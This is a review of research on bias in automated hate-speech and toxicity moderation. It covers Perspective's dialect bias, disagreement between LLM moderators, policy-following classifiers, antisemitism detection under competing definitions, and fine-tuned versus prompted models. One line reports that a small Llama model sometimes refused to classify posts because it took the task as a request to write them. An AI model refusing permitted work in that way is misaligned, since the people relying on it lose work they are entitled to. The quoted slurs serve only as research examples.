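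That is a good result for a fix that takes little effort, but most of the unevenness remained. The fix also requires someone to list the affected terms in advance, and it works less well for words such as "black" and "white" that have many other uses.

Jigsaw was unusually open about the problem. It publicly reported the failure and, according to its *Research* page, released datasets and based a competition on about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform. Yet later studies that Hartmann and colleagues cite found that the live service still flagged LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs too often.

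### African American English

A classifier can wrongly flag text as toxic because of its dialect, even when the text doesn't mention a group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English, the second sentence means the same as the first and isn't rude.

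To see where such a bias could come from, they examined two public collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. They inferred each tweet's dialect from its words, using a method developed on tweets, though Deas and colleagues found that it works poorly on web pages. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to carry the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

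Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and measured how often it wrongly applied these labels:

| Training data | Wrongly applied label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The classifier trained on the smaller collection correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of those in White-aligned English. Crowdworkers had probably labelled most of the African American English tweets as offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them would have high accuracy.

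A further test used tweets from people who had stated their race, instead of relying on dialect. The same classifier gave tweets by Black authors an average 20% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors. Nobody had labelled these tweets for offensiveness, so treating the gap as evidence of bias assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

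The evidence against Perspective is more mixed than the 95% example suggests. Its scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. The correlation with Black authorship was 0.04. Part of the difference may come from how researchers gathered the tweets. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, so words that raise toxicity scores are far more common in it than in ordinary conversation.

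The proposed fix was to show annotators a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. Without this information, crowdworkers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when they saw the likely dialect and to 30.1% when they saw the likely race. But the instructions in both conditions also told them that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so the experiment tested a new labelling rule as much as it tested awareness of dialect. Sap and colleagues also did not train a classifier on the new labels to see how many false alarms would disappear.

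### Annotators' politics

Some of the variation in toxicity labels comes from the annotators' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts. A second group of 173 rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The researchers left toxicity undefined because they wanted people's own reactions.

Among the 641 raters, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts much less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), and conservatives also rated these posts less offensive (−0.37). But conservatives found harmless swearing somewhat more offensive than liberals did (0.17). In the study with more posts, conservatives also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

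A more conservative annotator pool would therefore probably flag fewer posts for racism and more for profanity and dialect. A platform couldn't correct this by moving the classifier's threshold, because that would raise or lower both kinds of flag together.

Hiring annotators by race alone may not solve the dialect problem either. Black and white annotators gave similar ratings to posts in African American English, although only 13% of the larger group of annotators were Black.

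In an analysis they call a pilot, Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings of different annotators. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. They take this as a sign that Perspective underestimates racism in a similar way to the first group. The evidence is weak because both correlations are low, the difference between them just misses the usual standard of significance, and Perspective was scoring toxicity while the annotators were rating racism.

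### What outsiders could not establish about Perspective

Because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, Hartmann and colleagues describe Perspective's biases as measurable from outside but impossible to explain. The dialect bias might come from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments, and each would need a different fix.

Perspective's public definition of a toxic comment requires it to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let annotators apply the label if either condition held. So a rude remark that nobody would leave over could count as toxic in training even though it doesn't fit the definition that users read.

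Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving each version a number. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The new scores changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. A bias measured in one year may therefore not describe the service a year later. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a partial record.

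They also point out that Perspective looks bad partly because Jigsaw disclosed more than its competitors. In realistic tests, Perspective detected hate speech poorly but still did better than academic models.

Some of Perspective's errors may outlast the service in the training data of LLMs. Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to remove toxic text from training corpora. If biased labels led it to over-flag African American English and LGBTQ content, the filtered corpora contain less of both. Relabelling can't restore the missing text, and a benchmark scored with Perspective won't reveal the gap.

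### The same hateful sentence in seven systems

LLM-based moderators disagree widely about identical text. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated 958,500 hateful sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with hostile phrases, usually followed by a call to exclude or harm the group. Each group appears in the same 7,668 sentences, so if one system rates two groups differently, only their names can explain the difference.

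They tested Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four prompted LLMs. Average scores over all the sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service. These are the averages for two of the groups in six of the systems:

| System | Christians | "Woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.81 | 0.42 |
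| DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Perspective | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Average scores were highest when the target was a sexual orientation (0.82), race (0.79) or gender (0.77), and lower for class (0.58) and education (0.56).

These scores exaggerate the practical disagreement, because the systems don't share a scale and Perspective wasn't built to score hate speech. OpenAI's service flags a sentence at scores of about 0.40 or higher and Mistral's at about 0.63 or higher, so a lower score does not always mean that the sentence stays up.

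Much of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as hate speech, which is a matter of policy. The prompts deliberately left the term undefined, and many definitions protect religious groups but not political ones. OpenAI gave "woke people" a much lower score than Christians, which fits such a definition, while Mistral scored the two groups nearly equally, which fits a broader one. Usually without having read it, a platform that adopts either service also adopts its definition.

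Inconsistency within one system is harder to defend. Fasching and Lelkes asked the LLMs for both a score and a yes-or-no decision, and found that the score at which "yes" became more likely than "no" depended on the group, which a user couldn't see from the scores alone. For Mistral Large, this threshold was around 0.4 for Christians, around 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people.

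The researchers also generated friendly and neutral sentences to test for false alarms. On friendly sentences without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's service averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. When the friendly sentence contained a slur against Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 and those of OpenAI's service from 0.02 to 0.14.

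Informed people could defend either treatment of a slur. But a system that reacts to the word regardless of context will also flag its use by people who have reclaimed it, which is one of Perspective's old errors. The templates varied the target but not the dialect, so they can't show how LLM moderators treat African American English. Earlier tests found dialect prejudice in LLMs, which is a good reason to test for this separately. Newer LLMs may also make different moderation decisions.

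### Models trained to follow a written policy

Platforms can supply their own definition of toxicity instead of relying on one they cannot see. The simplest way is to prompt a mid-sized model with instructions. *Cost-Effective Hate Speech Detection in Portuguese Using Lightweight LLMs* (Cardoso, Ribeiro and Batista, 2026) tried this with seven models of 3 to 27 billion parameters and found only moderate agreement with human annotators.

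Some developers therefore train models specifically to apply whatever policy they receive. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has a 20-billion-parameter version, writes out its reasoning before it classifies. CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model from Zentropi, answers only 0 or 1 and runs on a single graphics processor. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method.

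Their main idea is to show the model the same text under policies that contradict each other. "Close the border and send them home" might violate a policy against calls for deportation but comply with one that bans only threats of violence. A model that had only learned what hate speech usually looks like would get one of these cases wrong, so getting both right requires reading the policy.

For each of seven kinds of harm, the team wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some kinds of harm, they also made small changes to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. A moderation tool powered by GPT-4 labelled every text twice, under two differently worded versions of the same policy. Where the two labels differed, a person decided, and the team rewrote the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

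These are the F1 scores, in percent:

| Test | CoPE (9 billion) | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, own test set | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Hate speech, public ETHOS dataset | 84 | 84 | 74 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | 49 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 |

CoPE's large lead over Llama 3.1, a general model of about the same size, suggests that training matters more than the number of parameters. Its lead over GPT-4o is less certain, because CoPE was trained on labels made by the same procedure as those in the team's own tests, and the two models tied on the public dataset. On that dataset, CoPE wrongly flagged more content (80% precision, against 91% for GPT-4o), while GPT-4o missed more of what it should have flagged (78% recall, against 88% for CoPE).

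In principle this training addresses group bias directly, because the policy, rather than the model's associations, determines who is protected. The published scores are broken down by kind of harm, not by target group or dialect, so they don't show whether it succeeds. It may not, because CoPE is built on Google's Gemma 2, and Debevc and colleagues found very uneven false-alarm rates in the later Gemma 3. The double labelling also can't catch a bias that affects both sets of labels. If the GPT-4 tool misreads a dialect under both wordings, the labels agree and nobody reviews them.

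The method also needs policies that different readers apply in the same way. Chakrabarti and colleagues excluded rules about an author's intentions or the truth of a claim. Policies on most contested categories meet this standard only if someone first settles the dispute in the text, which is particularly hard for antisemitism. Hartmann and colleagues add that with such models, whoever writes the policy chooses the definition, and that users rarely keep track of which version they applied.

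### Telltale words in models below a billion parameters

Newer small models can still react to identity terms much as Jigsaw's early classifier did. The workshop paper *Implicit Hate Target Span Identification in Zero- and Few-Shot Settings* (Boudraa, Favre and Urena, 2025) tested whether encoders and small generative models of up to about 1 billion parameters could mark the words that carry a veiled attack. Many wrongly treated "Non-binary is a concept for progressive people" as hate speech, and many overlooked "Women are too emotional for politics".

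Boudraa and colleagues conclude that the models often confuse political discussion or advocacy with hate. They give examples but no error rate, and their analysis of topics covered posts the models had missed, so it can't show how often the models flag harmless advocacy. A GPT model had also produced the labels for the marked words, so some of the errors may come from that model. Still, the examples show that more pretraining and a newer design haven't removed the problem.

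Size didn't determine performance within this range. RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters, scored 72.5 and 75.8 on the two main datasets, slightly above the 70.8 and 74.2 of a Llama model with 1 billion.

### Repairing labels and repairing pretraining

Researchers can test any system that returns a label, including a closed LLM, for group bias by using template sentences or comparing false-alarm rates across dialects. These tests don't require knowing where the bias comes from, though that matters for fixing it.

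Bias from labelled data is easier to repair if a team has access to the data. Dixon and colleagues could count the words, add 4,620 passages, retrain the model and use a control to confirm that the balance of the examples was responsible. Prejudice among annotators is harder to remove because someone has to decide whose judgement to follow, but a team can still change the instructions and collect new labels. For comparable control over pretraining, a team would have to train the LLM again on different text. The partisan versions of RoBERTa and the tests by Casanova and colleagues showed that neither fine-tuning nor better prompts fully substitute for that.

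This advantage depends more on access to the labels than on the size of the model. Perspective was a specialised classifier, but its users couldn't inspect or correct the annotations, so bias from the labels was as hard for them to repair as bias from pretraining. A team that fine-tunes a small model on its own documented labels can inspect and correct those labels.

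## Antisemitism detection under a disputed definition

A team that labels its own training data still has to decide what the labels mean. Governments, Jewish organisations and scholars have argued for years about what counts as antisemitism, mostly over statements about Israel. Two definitions dominate the dispute, and a post can be antisemitic under one but not under the other.

### The IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration

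The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental organisation, adopted a non-binding working definition of antisemitism in 2016. IHRA (2016) describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews" and adds 11 examples. A group of scholars later wrote the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism (2021) as an alternative. It defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews" and adds 15 guidelines, ten of them about Israel and Palestine.

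The two texts agree on the older forms of antisemitism and on some speech about Israel:

| Statement | IHRA | Jerusalem Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Jews secretly control governments or the media | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
| All Jews are to blame for what Israel does | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
| Israel is committing blood libel, the medieval charge of ritual child murder | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
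| The existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour | Antisemitic | Not in itself |
| Israel must meet a standard that no other democracy has to meet | Antisemitic | Not in itself |
| Israel's policies resemble those of the Nazis | Antisemitic | Not mentioned |
| People should boycott Israel | Not mentioned | Not in itself |

Both the IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration leave room for judgement. Under the IHRA definition, the listed examples "could" be antisemitic depending on the overall context, but criticism of Israel similar to that made of any other country is not antisemitic. The Jerusalem Declaration classifies its examples only "on the face of it", and it counts as antisemitic denying Jews in Israel the right to exist and flourish as Jews.

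Supporters of the IHRA definition value its examples about Israel, which the American Jewish Committee's guide *The Working Definition of Antisemitism* calls the most useful and, for some, the most controversial. They also point to its wide use, and NGO Monitor's *The Jerusalem Declaration’s Bogus Definition of Anti-Semitism* counts thirty governments that have adopted it. Critics, including supporters of the Jerusalem Declaration in The Forward's *A new declaration aims to fight antisemitism without curtailing free speech*, object that people use the IHRA definition to silence legitimate speech about Israel and Palestine. Kenneth Stern, the definition's author, has led many of the objections, according to Prince-Gibson (2021) in *How the IHRA definition of antisemitism became a political hand grenade*.

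The declaration's supporters say it is clearer and protects open debate. The Algemeiner's opinion article *Yet Another Attempt to Sanitize Anti-Zionism* replies that the declaration's real purpose is to let anti-Zionists call for the end of the Jewish state without being accused of antisemitism. Some pro-Palestinian writers also reject the declaration. New Politics' *Understanding Antisemitism Is About More Than Israel and Palestine* defends it against both camps, arguing that antisemitism is much older than Israel.

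### One post, two gold labels

An invented post reads: "Israel was a racist project from the day it was founded. Boycott it until everyone between the river and the sea has the same vote." An annotator who follows the IHRA examples will probably mark it as antisemitic, because it closely matches the example about a racist endeavour. Under the Jerusalem Declaration, opposing Zionism, calling for a boycott and demanding equal rights for all inhabitants are not antisemitic in themselves, so the gold label becomes "not antisemitic".

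No classifier can be right under both definitions on posts where they disagree. Suppose 180 of 1,000 posts are antisemitic under IHRA, and only 120 of those, and no others, are antisemitic under the declaration. A classifier that reproduces the IHRA labels perfectly would have a precision of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80 when scored against the declaration. Any label a classifier gives one of the 60 disputed posts is wrong under one of the definitions, so its errors under the two add up to at least 60.

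### Eight LLMs on tweets labelled under IHRA

The main English test data come from *Antisemitic Messages?* (Jikeli, Karali and colleagues, 2023), in which trained annotators labelled tweets strictly by the IHRA definition. Anyone who marked a tweet as antisemitic had to select the part of the definition that applied. Annotators could also record that they personally disagreed with the result, which was meant to keep their own definitions out of the labels. Two annotators labelled each tweet, and their agreement before discussion was a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. The team removed the few tweets on which the pair still disagreed after discussion, so the test data lack some of the hardest cases.

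Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, used a later version with 11,315 tweets, of which 17% were antisemitic. They tested eight open LLMs with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Their most successful prompt led the model through five steps:

1. Break the post into parts.
2. Look for sarcasm, coded language, quotation and news reporting.
3. Decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
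4. Compare the post with the IHRA definition and examples.
5. Judge the author's stance towards Jews.

The researchers ran this prompt 30 times per tweet and took the majority answer. They excluded two Gemma models that had flagged far too many tweets. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an F1 of 0.66 for the antisemitic class. Its score was 0.09 lower when the prompt gave the same definition and examples without the five steps.

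On the first version of the data, with 6,941 tweets, Patel and colleagues could compare Llama with a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The last row of this table is a crude baseline calculated from Jikeli and colleagues' counts. It flags only the tweets that the team had found by searching for the slur "ZioNazi":

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, guided prompt | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
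| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Flag one slur | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

A classifier that recognises only one word can reach an F1 of 0.53, because searching for that word supplied 467 of the 1,250 antisemitic tweets. Many of those 467 labels probably rest on the IHRA definition's example about Nazi comparisons. The Jerusalem Declaration has no such guideline, so an annotator using it would have to judge those tweets by the rest of their content.

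The comparison with GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about small models, because GPT-3.5 is itself an LLM. The data was also unfamiliar to it, because Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević (2024), in *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?*, had trained it on comments from news sites and social media that another project had labelled under its own IHRA-based scheme. A model fine-tuned on Jikeli and colleagues' labels would have had the advantage of learning how that team applied the definition.

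### Evidence on small encoders

Patel and colleagues did not fine-tune a small encoder on the same tweets, which would have been the most useful comparison. The closest evidence comes from Steffen and colleagues, who trained a BERT-like model and GPT-3.5 on the same comments, with the same labels and definition. They call the small model's results satisfactory, but the larger GPT-3.5 did significantly better on the test comments and on new topics and sources.

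Background knowledge may be part of the reason, since much antisemitic language is coded. Halevy (2023), in *A Group-Specific Approach to NLP for Hate Speech Detection*, used tweets from users who had put triple parentheses around names, a code for marking people as Jewish. She tested DistilBERT and a simpler classifier both on the tweets alone and with short descriptions added of any antisemitic events, people or slurs the tweets mentioned. The descriptions raised F1 by 6 to 20%. The result is preliminary, because only 380 of the 4,630 tweets were hateful, but it suggests that a developer can supply some of the knowledge a small model lacks.

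A classifier trained to detect a related category, such as toxicity, is a poor substitute for one trained to detect antisemitism. Steffen and colleagues ran Perspective on about 57,000 comments, and 75% of the antisemitic ones had a toxicity score below 0.5. Words for Jews and Israel also strongly affected the service's score for attacks on identity. The median was 0.59 for harmless comments that contained such a word and 0.49 for antisemitic comments that didn't.

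Newer LLMs appear to do much better in *Testing Next-Generation AI to Better Detect Antisemitism*, a 2025 test by the US advocacy group Blue Square Alliance. Three models reached F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.89 for the antisemitic class. One was Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the model that scored 0.66 for Patel and colleagues, so much of the difference probably comes from the test rather than the models. The group used about 450 selected posts, 37% of them antisemitic, and left out replies and anything that depended on recent events. It also told the models to label ambiguous posts as not antisemitic.

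### What supplying the definition changed

In single runs by Patel and colleagues, most models performed the same or slightly worse with the short IHRA definition than with a bare request to classify the post, even though the labels were made under IHRA. A model that applied whatever definition it received should have improved. Adding the 11 examples improved most models but made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B worse. When the researchers removed one step at a time from the guided prompt, most models seemed to do slightly better without the reminder to follow IHRA. The steps about sarcasm, awareness-raising and the author's stance helped more.

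This doesn't prove that the models failed to use the definition. Five of the eight cited IHRA on their own when asked to define antisemitism, so supplying the text may have added little to what they were already using. The two models that got worse were among the three that didn't cite it. Patel and colleagues tried only one definition. A better test would also give the models the Jerusalem Declaration and count how many labels on disputed posts change.

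The mistakes also suggest that the models reacted to words more than to rules. Patel and colleagues sorted 260 posts that all eight models had got wrong. Offensive language, tone or stereotypes accounted for 28% of the posts and most of the false alarms, while quotations or news reports accounted for 25% of the posts and most of the misses. The models flagged a tweet in which a typo turned "likes" into an anti-Jewish slur, and another about a baseball player whose nickname, Kiké, resembles the same slur. They also flagged a sarcastic post mocking conspiracy theories about George Soros.

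Some errors had causes outside the models. The annotators could open links and read whole threads, while the models received only the text. One missed tweet reported that a French broadcaster had fired a Palestinian journalist for exposing Israel's crimes. Its gold label is "antisemitic", but the words alone do not clearly match any IHRA example.

Some models also failed to give a usable answer. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused because it took the request to classify a post as a request to write one. The guided prompt almost eliminated these refusals.

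### Incident reports without the disputed cases

Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, tried to avoid the dispute over definitions. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on reports of incidents such as assaults, vandalism and threats. One collection came from the AMCHA Initiative, which tracks antisemitism on US campuses. Its categories include denying Jews self-determination, demonising Israel and boycott activity. The researchers dropped reports that carried only these labels and kept 4,410 that they considered antisemitic under both the IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration.

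GPT-4o recognised 94% of these incidents, and 98% of 4,522 from the Anti-Defamation League, another monitoring group. It raised no false alarms on invented reports of harmless events such as a Passover meal or a folk dance class. These scores apply to clear cases, because the researchers had removed disputed incidents and the harmless events were easy to recognise.

GPT-4o did much worse on student newspapers. Experts read 224 recent articles that mentioned Jews, Israel, Palestine or Gaza, and found that 19 described an antisemitic incident. GPT-4o found 10 of the 19 and wrongly flagged 27 others, a precision of 27%. These numbers are small, but most of the articles it flagged for a monitoring group would have been false alarms.

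The prompt may also have reintroduced the disputed definition. To avoid prejudging the Israel-related categories, Halevy and colleagues opened the prompt with a minimal definition from Wikipedia. But it then described "antisemitic expression" as whatever the US State Department's definition covers, and the department uses IHRA's. GPT-4o may therefore have flagged some articles for criticism of Israel that the researchers had meant to exclude.

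Definitions had mixed effects here too. Explaining each label raised GPT-4o's average F1 on types of hostile speech from 56% to 67% but didn't help with physical acts, where worked examples were more useful. On the Anti-Defamation League's reports, definitions lowered GPT-4o's detection rate from 98% to 91%. They also raised Llama's false alarm rate on the harmless events from 1.6% to 13.4%.

The researchers used prompting rather than fine-tuning because they considered it more practical for the organisations that would use the tool, and because they had few examples of each type of incident.

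### Twenty-six categories in German

Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media following the October 7 Attacks*, labelled 125,718 Facebook and Telegram posts from the three months before and after the Hamas attack of 2023. They based their 26-category codebook on the IHRA definition, but several categories go beyond its wording, including sweeping comparisons of Israel with apartheid South Africa, descriptions of Israel as a colonial project, broad boycott calls, and accusations of genocide against Palestinians. Under the Jerusalem Declaration, the first three are not antisemitic in themselves.

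A specialist in antisemitism labelled 803 posts, and a second coder independently labelled half of them. On whether a post was antisemitic, the two coders agreed with a kappa of 0.72. Among 15 prompted open LLMs, Google's Gemma 4 31B had the best F1, 0.83. For the full collection, Wiedemann and Wehrend chose OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 0.79 but ran about five times faster. They did not test a small fine-tuned model.

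Agreement and accuracy varied widely between categories:

| Category | Agreement between coders (kappa) | F1 of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Boycott calls | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Colonialism analogy | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Apartheid analogy | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Jewish power and conspiracy | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Genocide accusation | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Jews or Israel as evil | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Jews or Israelis as immoral | 0.32 | 0.37 |
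| Double standards | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Some of these figures rest on very few posts (three for double standards), but both the coders and the model recognised apartheid analogies more easily than portrayals of Jews as immoral. Coders can agree that a post contains the analogy, and so produce a high kappa, without agreeing on whether the analogy is antisemitic.

The definition also affects the study's findings. The model labelled 15.9% of Telegram posts and about 1.7% of Facebook posts as antisemitic, with increases on both platforms after the attack. Conspiracy claims were the largest category on Telegram, and these are antisemitic under either definition. On Facebook, the largest category after the attack was the accusation of genocide. Wiedemann and Wehrend acknowledge that a growing number of observers think the criteria for genocide have been met in Gaza, but argue that this was probably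 not yet true in the months they studied. Someone who disagreed, or who treated the accusation as ordinary criticism of a state, would report a smaller rise on Facebook.

The error rates on the 803 posts don't apply to the full collection either. They imply that gpt-oss-120b wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless test posts, yet it flagged under 2% of all Facebook posts. Wiedemann and Wehrend chose many of the test posts because LLMs had marked them as candidates, so the test posts were harder to classify than ordinary ones. The test results therefore can't be used to determine how many of the flagged Facebook posts were antisemitic, even under the study's own codebook.

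### A definition in the labels or in the prompt

A fine-tuned classifier learns the definition of antisemitism used to label its training examples. Critics can read the tweets, see how annotators labelled the disputed ones, and object. Changing the definition takes a lot of work, because people must relabel the examples and retrain the model. Jikeli and colleagues' method could reduce this work. Their annotators recorded which part of the IHRA text applied to each tweet, so a team that preferred the Jerusalem Declaration could start with the tweets marked under IHRA examples that the Declaration treats differently. But the data Jikeli and colleagues published gave only a yes-or-no label for each tweet.

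Changing the definition in an LLM's prompt takes a few minutes, but the labels may not change with it. If most models already associate antisemitism with IHRA, a project that puts the declaration in its prompt may still get labels close to IHRA's. That would be a training-data bias in favour of the more widely adopted text, though none of these studies tested for it. Developers of policy-following moderation models such as CoPE train against this problem, and users of other LLMs can check for it by having the model label a few dozen disputed posts under both definitions. A model that follows its prompt should change its answer on the invented boycott post but not on a claim that Jews control the banks.

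Neither method handles context well. The declaration allows annotators to consider a speaker's intentions, past statements and identity, since hostility to Israel may express hatred of Jews or reflect a Palestinian's own experience. Wiedemann and Wehrend consider the declaration difficult to use at scale because it depends on this context, and they chose IHRA as their starting point. But IHRA also requires attention to context, and ease of automation is a weak reason to take one side in a political dispute.

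They tried adding account names so that a model could tell a Jewish newspaper's report about antisemitism from an antisemitic post. This helped many of the older models but did not consistently help the newest, and gpt-oss-120b's precision stayed at 0.74. Adding names also risks the kind of bias that Vallejo Vera and Driggers found with party names.

Labelling descriptive categories separately partly avoids the dispute over the definition. If a dataset records "apartheid analogy", "boycott call" and "conspiracy claim" instead of only "antisemitic", readers can count the categories that their own definition includes. This works with a small fine-tuned model or a prompted LLM, but only for categories that the classifier recognises reliably. In the German study, about half of the 26 categories had an F1 below 0.5.

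## Partisan, false and extremist content: fine-tuned models against prompted ones

The best evidence for small fine-tuned models comes from tests on slanted news, false stories and misleading posts about COVID-19. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting on ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian. The best small fine-tuned model outscored the best prompted LLM on all ten. Some of the gaps are so large that differences in the models' abilities probably don't fully explain them.

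### Ten datasets and more than fifty prompts

Two of the datasets cover hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) news, one using headlines and the other full articles. Two more sort articles into left, centre and right, three separate true from fake news, and three contain tweets about COVID-19 that annotators labelled as harmful to society or not. The training sets range from 645 to 45,066 texts.

The small models were seven encoders, the smallest being RoBERTa-base with 125 million parameters. The LLMs were Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which have roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. The team tested the LLMs both with prompting and after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This made it possible to assess separately whether training on examples helps and whether a small model is enough.

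The team tested each LLM with up to 19 prompts. The simplest contained only the task and the labels. Others added a definition by a political scientist, a codebook, or a list of reasoning steps to work through before answering. The rest included up to ten labelled examples, which the team picked either at random or with an algorithm that selects for variety.

These are the best F1 scores of each kind, in percent. They are weighted averages, in which larger classes count for more:

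| Dataset | Encoder | Fine-tuned LLM | Prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan headlines, English | 85.0 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Hyperpartisan articles, English | 86.5 | 82.0 | 81.0 |
| Left, centre or right (Qbias), English | 67.4 | 78.7 | 44.1 |
| Left, centre or right (CLEF 2023), English | 67.8 | 80.2 | 47.6 |
| Fake news headlines, English | 89.3 | 94.5 | 62.3 |
| Fake news, Spanish | 86.3 | 82.3 | 67.9 |
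| Fake news, Portuguese | 95.7 | 97.6 | 36.4 |
| Harmful tweets, English | 92.3 | 92.0 | 83.4 |
| Harmful tweets, Arabic | 88.3 | 86.7 | 85.1 |
| Harmful tweets, Bulgarian | 96.6 | 94.6 | 86.4 |

The last column overstates how well prompting usually works, because it shows the best of more than 50 combinations of LLM and prompt, chosen by their scores on the test data. A researcher who had to pick one prompt in advance would usually do worse.

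### Where encoders won and where fine-tuned LLMs won

Encoders came first on six datasets and fine-tuned LLMs on four. RoBERTa-large, with 354 million parameters, did best on hyperpartisan headlines, but its advantage over the best prompt was about nine of the 201 test headlines, which could be chance. On full articles, the advantage was about 34 of 628, which is more convincing.

Fine-tuning the LLMs sometimes made them worse on these articles. Qwen scored 81.0 with the codebook in its prompt and 67.7 after fine-tuning, while Mistral scored 78.4 with its best prompt and 73.3 after fine-tuning. The training set had only 645 articles, which may have been too few with the settings the team used. Across all ten datasets, though, fine-tuning an LLM beat prompting the same LLM in 25 of 30 cases.

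On political leaning, the fine-tuned LLMs were 11 to 12 points ahead of the encoders and more than 30 points ahead of any prompt. The most accurate prompt was right 47.1% of the time. Always answering "left" would have been right 50% of the time, because half of the CLEF test articles have that label.

Maggini and colleagues suggest that encoders are better at picking up features of language, because they read a text in both directions, while LLMs do better when the task requires knowledge of the world. The results on Spanish fake news don't fit this explanation, because an encoder, ModernBERT-large, won by four points. Another encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, scored only 57.7 on the same articles, so the choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice between an encoder and an LLM.

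The high scores on harmful tweets are less informative than they look. Only about 3% of the 325 Bulgarian test tweets, or roughly ten, are harmful, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have a weighted F1 of about 95.5. That is higher than every LLM's score and one point below the best encoder's. The Arabic win for encoders depends on XLM-RoBERTa, whose accuracy is listed as exactly 91.7% in all three languages, an odd coincidence. The next-best encoder scored 81.5 in Arabic, below the best prompt, so encoders may have won only nine of the ten comparisons rather than all ten.

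### Scores worse than guessing

The prompted scores on fake news may understate how well a model can tell true stories from fake ones. The Spanish test set has equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right about half the time, but Mistral was right only 14.5% of the time with the plain prompt. Either it separated the stories quite well and gave them the wrong labels, or it gave many answers that the scoring program couldn't read. If every answer was readable, swapping the labels would raise its accuracy to 85.5%, about the same as the best fine-tuned model's.

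Qwen's scores on the same articles suggest a technical problem as well. Its F1 stayed between 61.9 and 67.9 with one to nine random examples in the prompt, then dropped to 23.6 with ten. A tenth example is unlikely to have reduced the model's ability to detect fake news that much. On the Portuguese stories, which are also evenly divided, no prompt reached 50% accuracy.

In the English fake-news test set, 74% of the headlines are true. Always answering "true" would give a weighted F1 of about 63, slightly above the best prompt's 62.3. The models may simply have been bad at the task here, since a headline of 17 tokens gives them little information.

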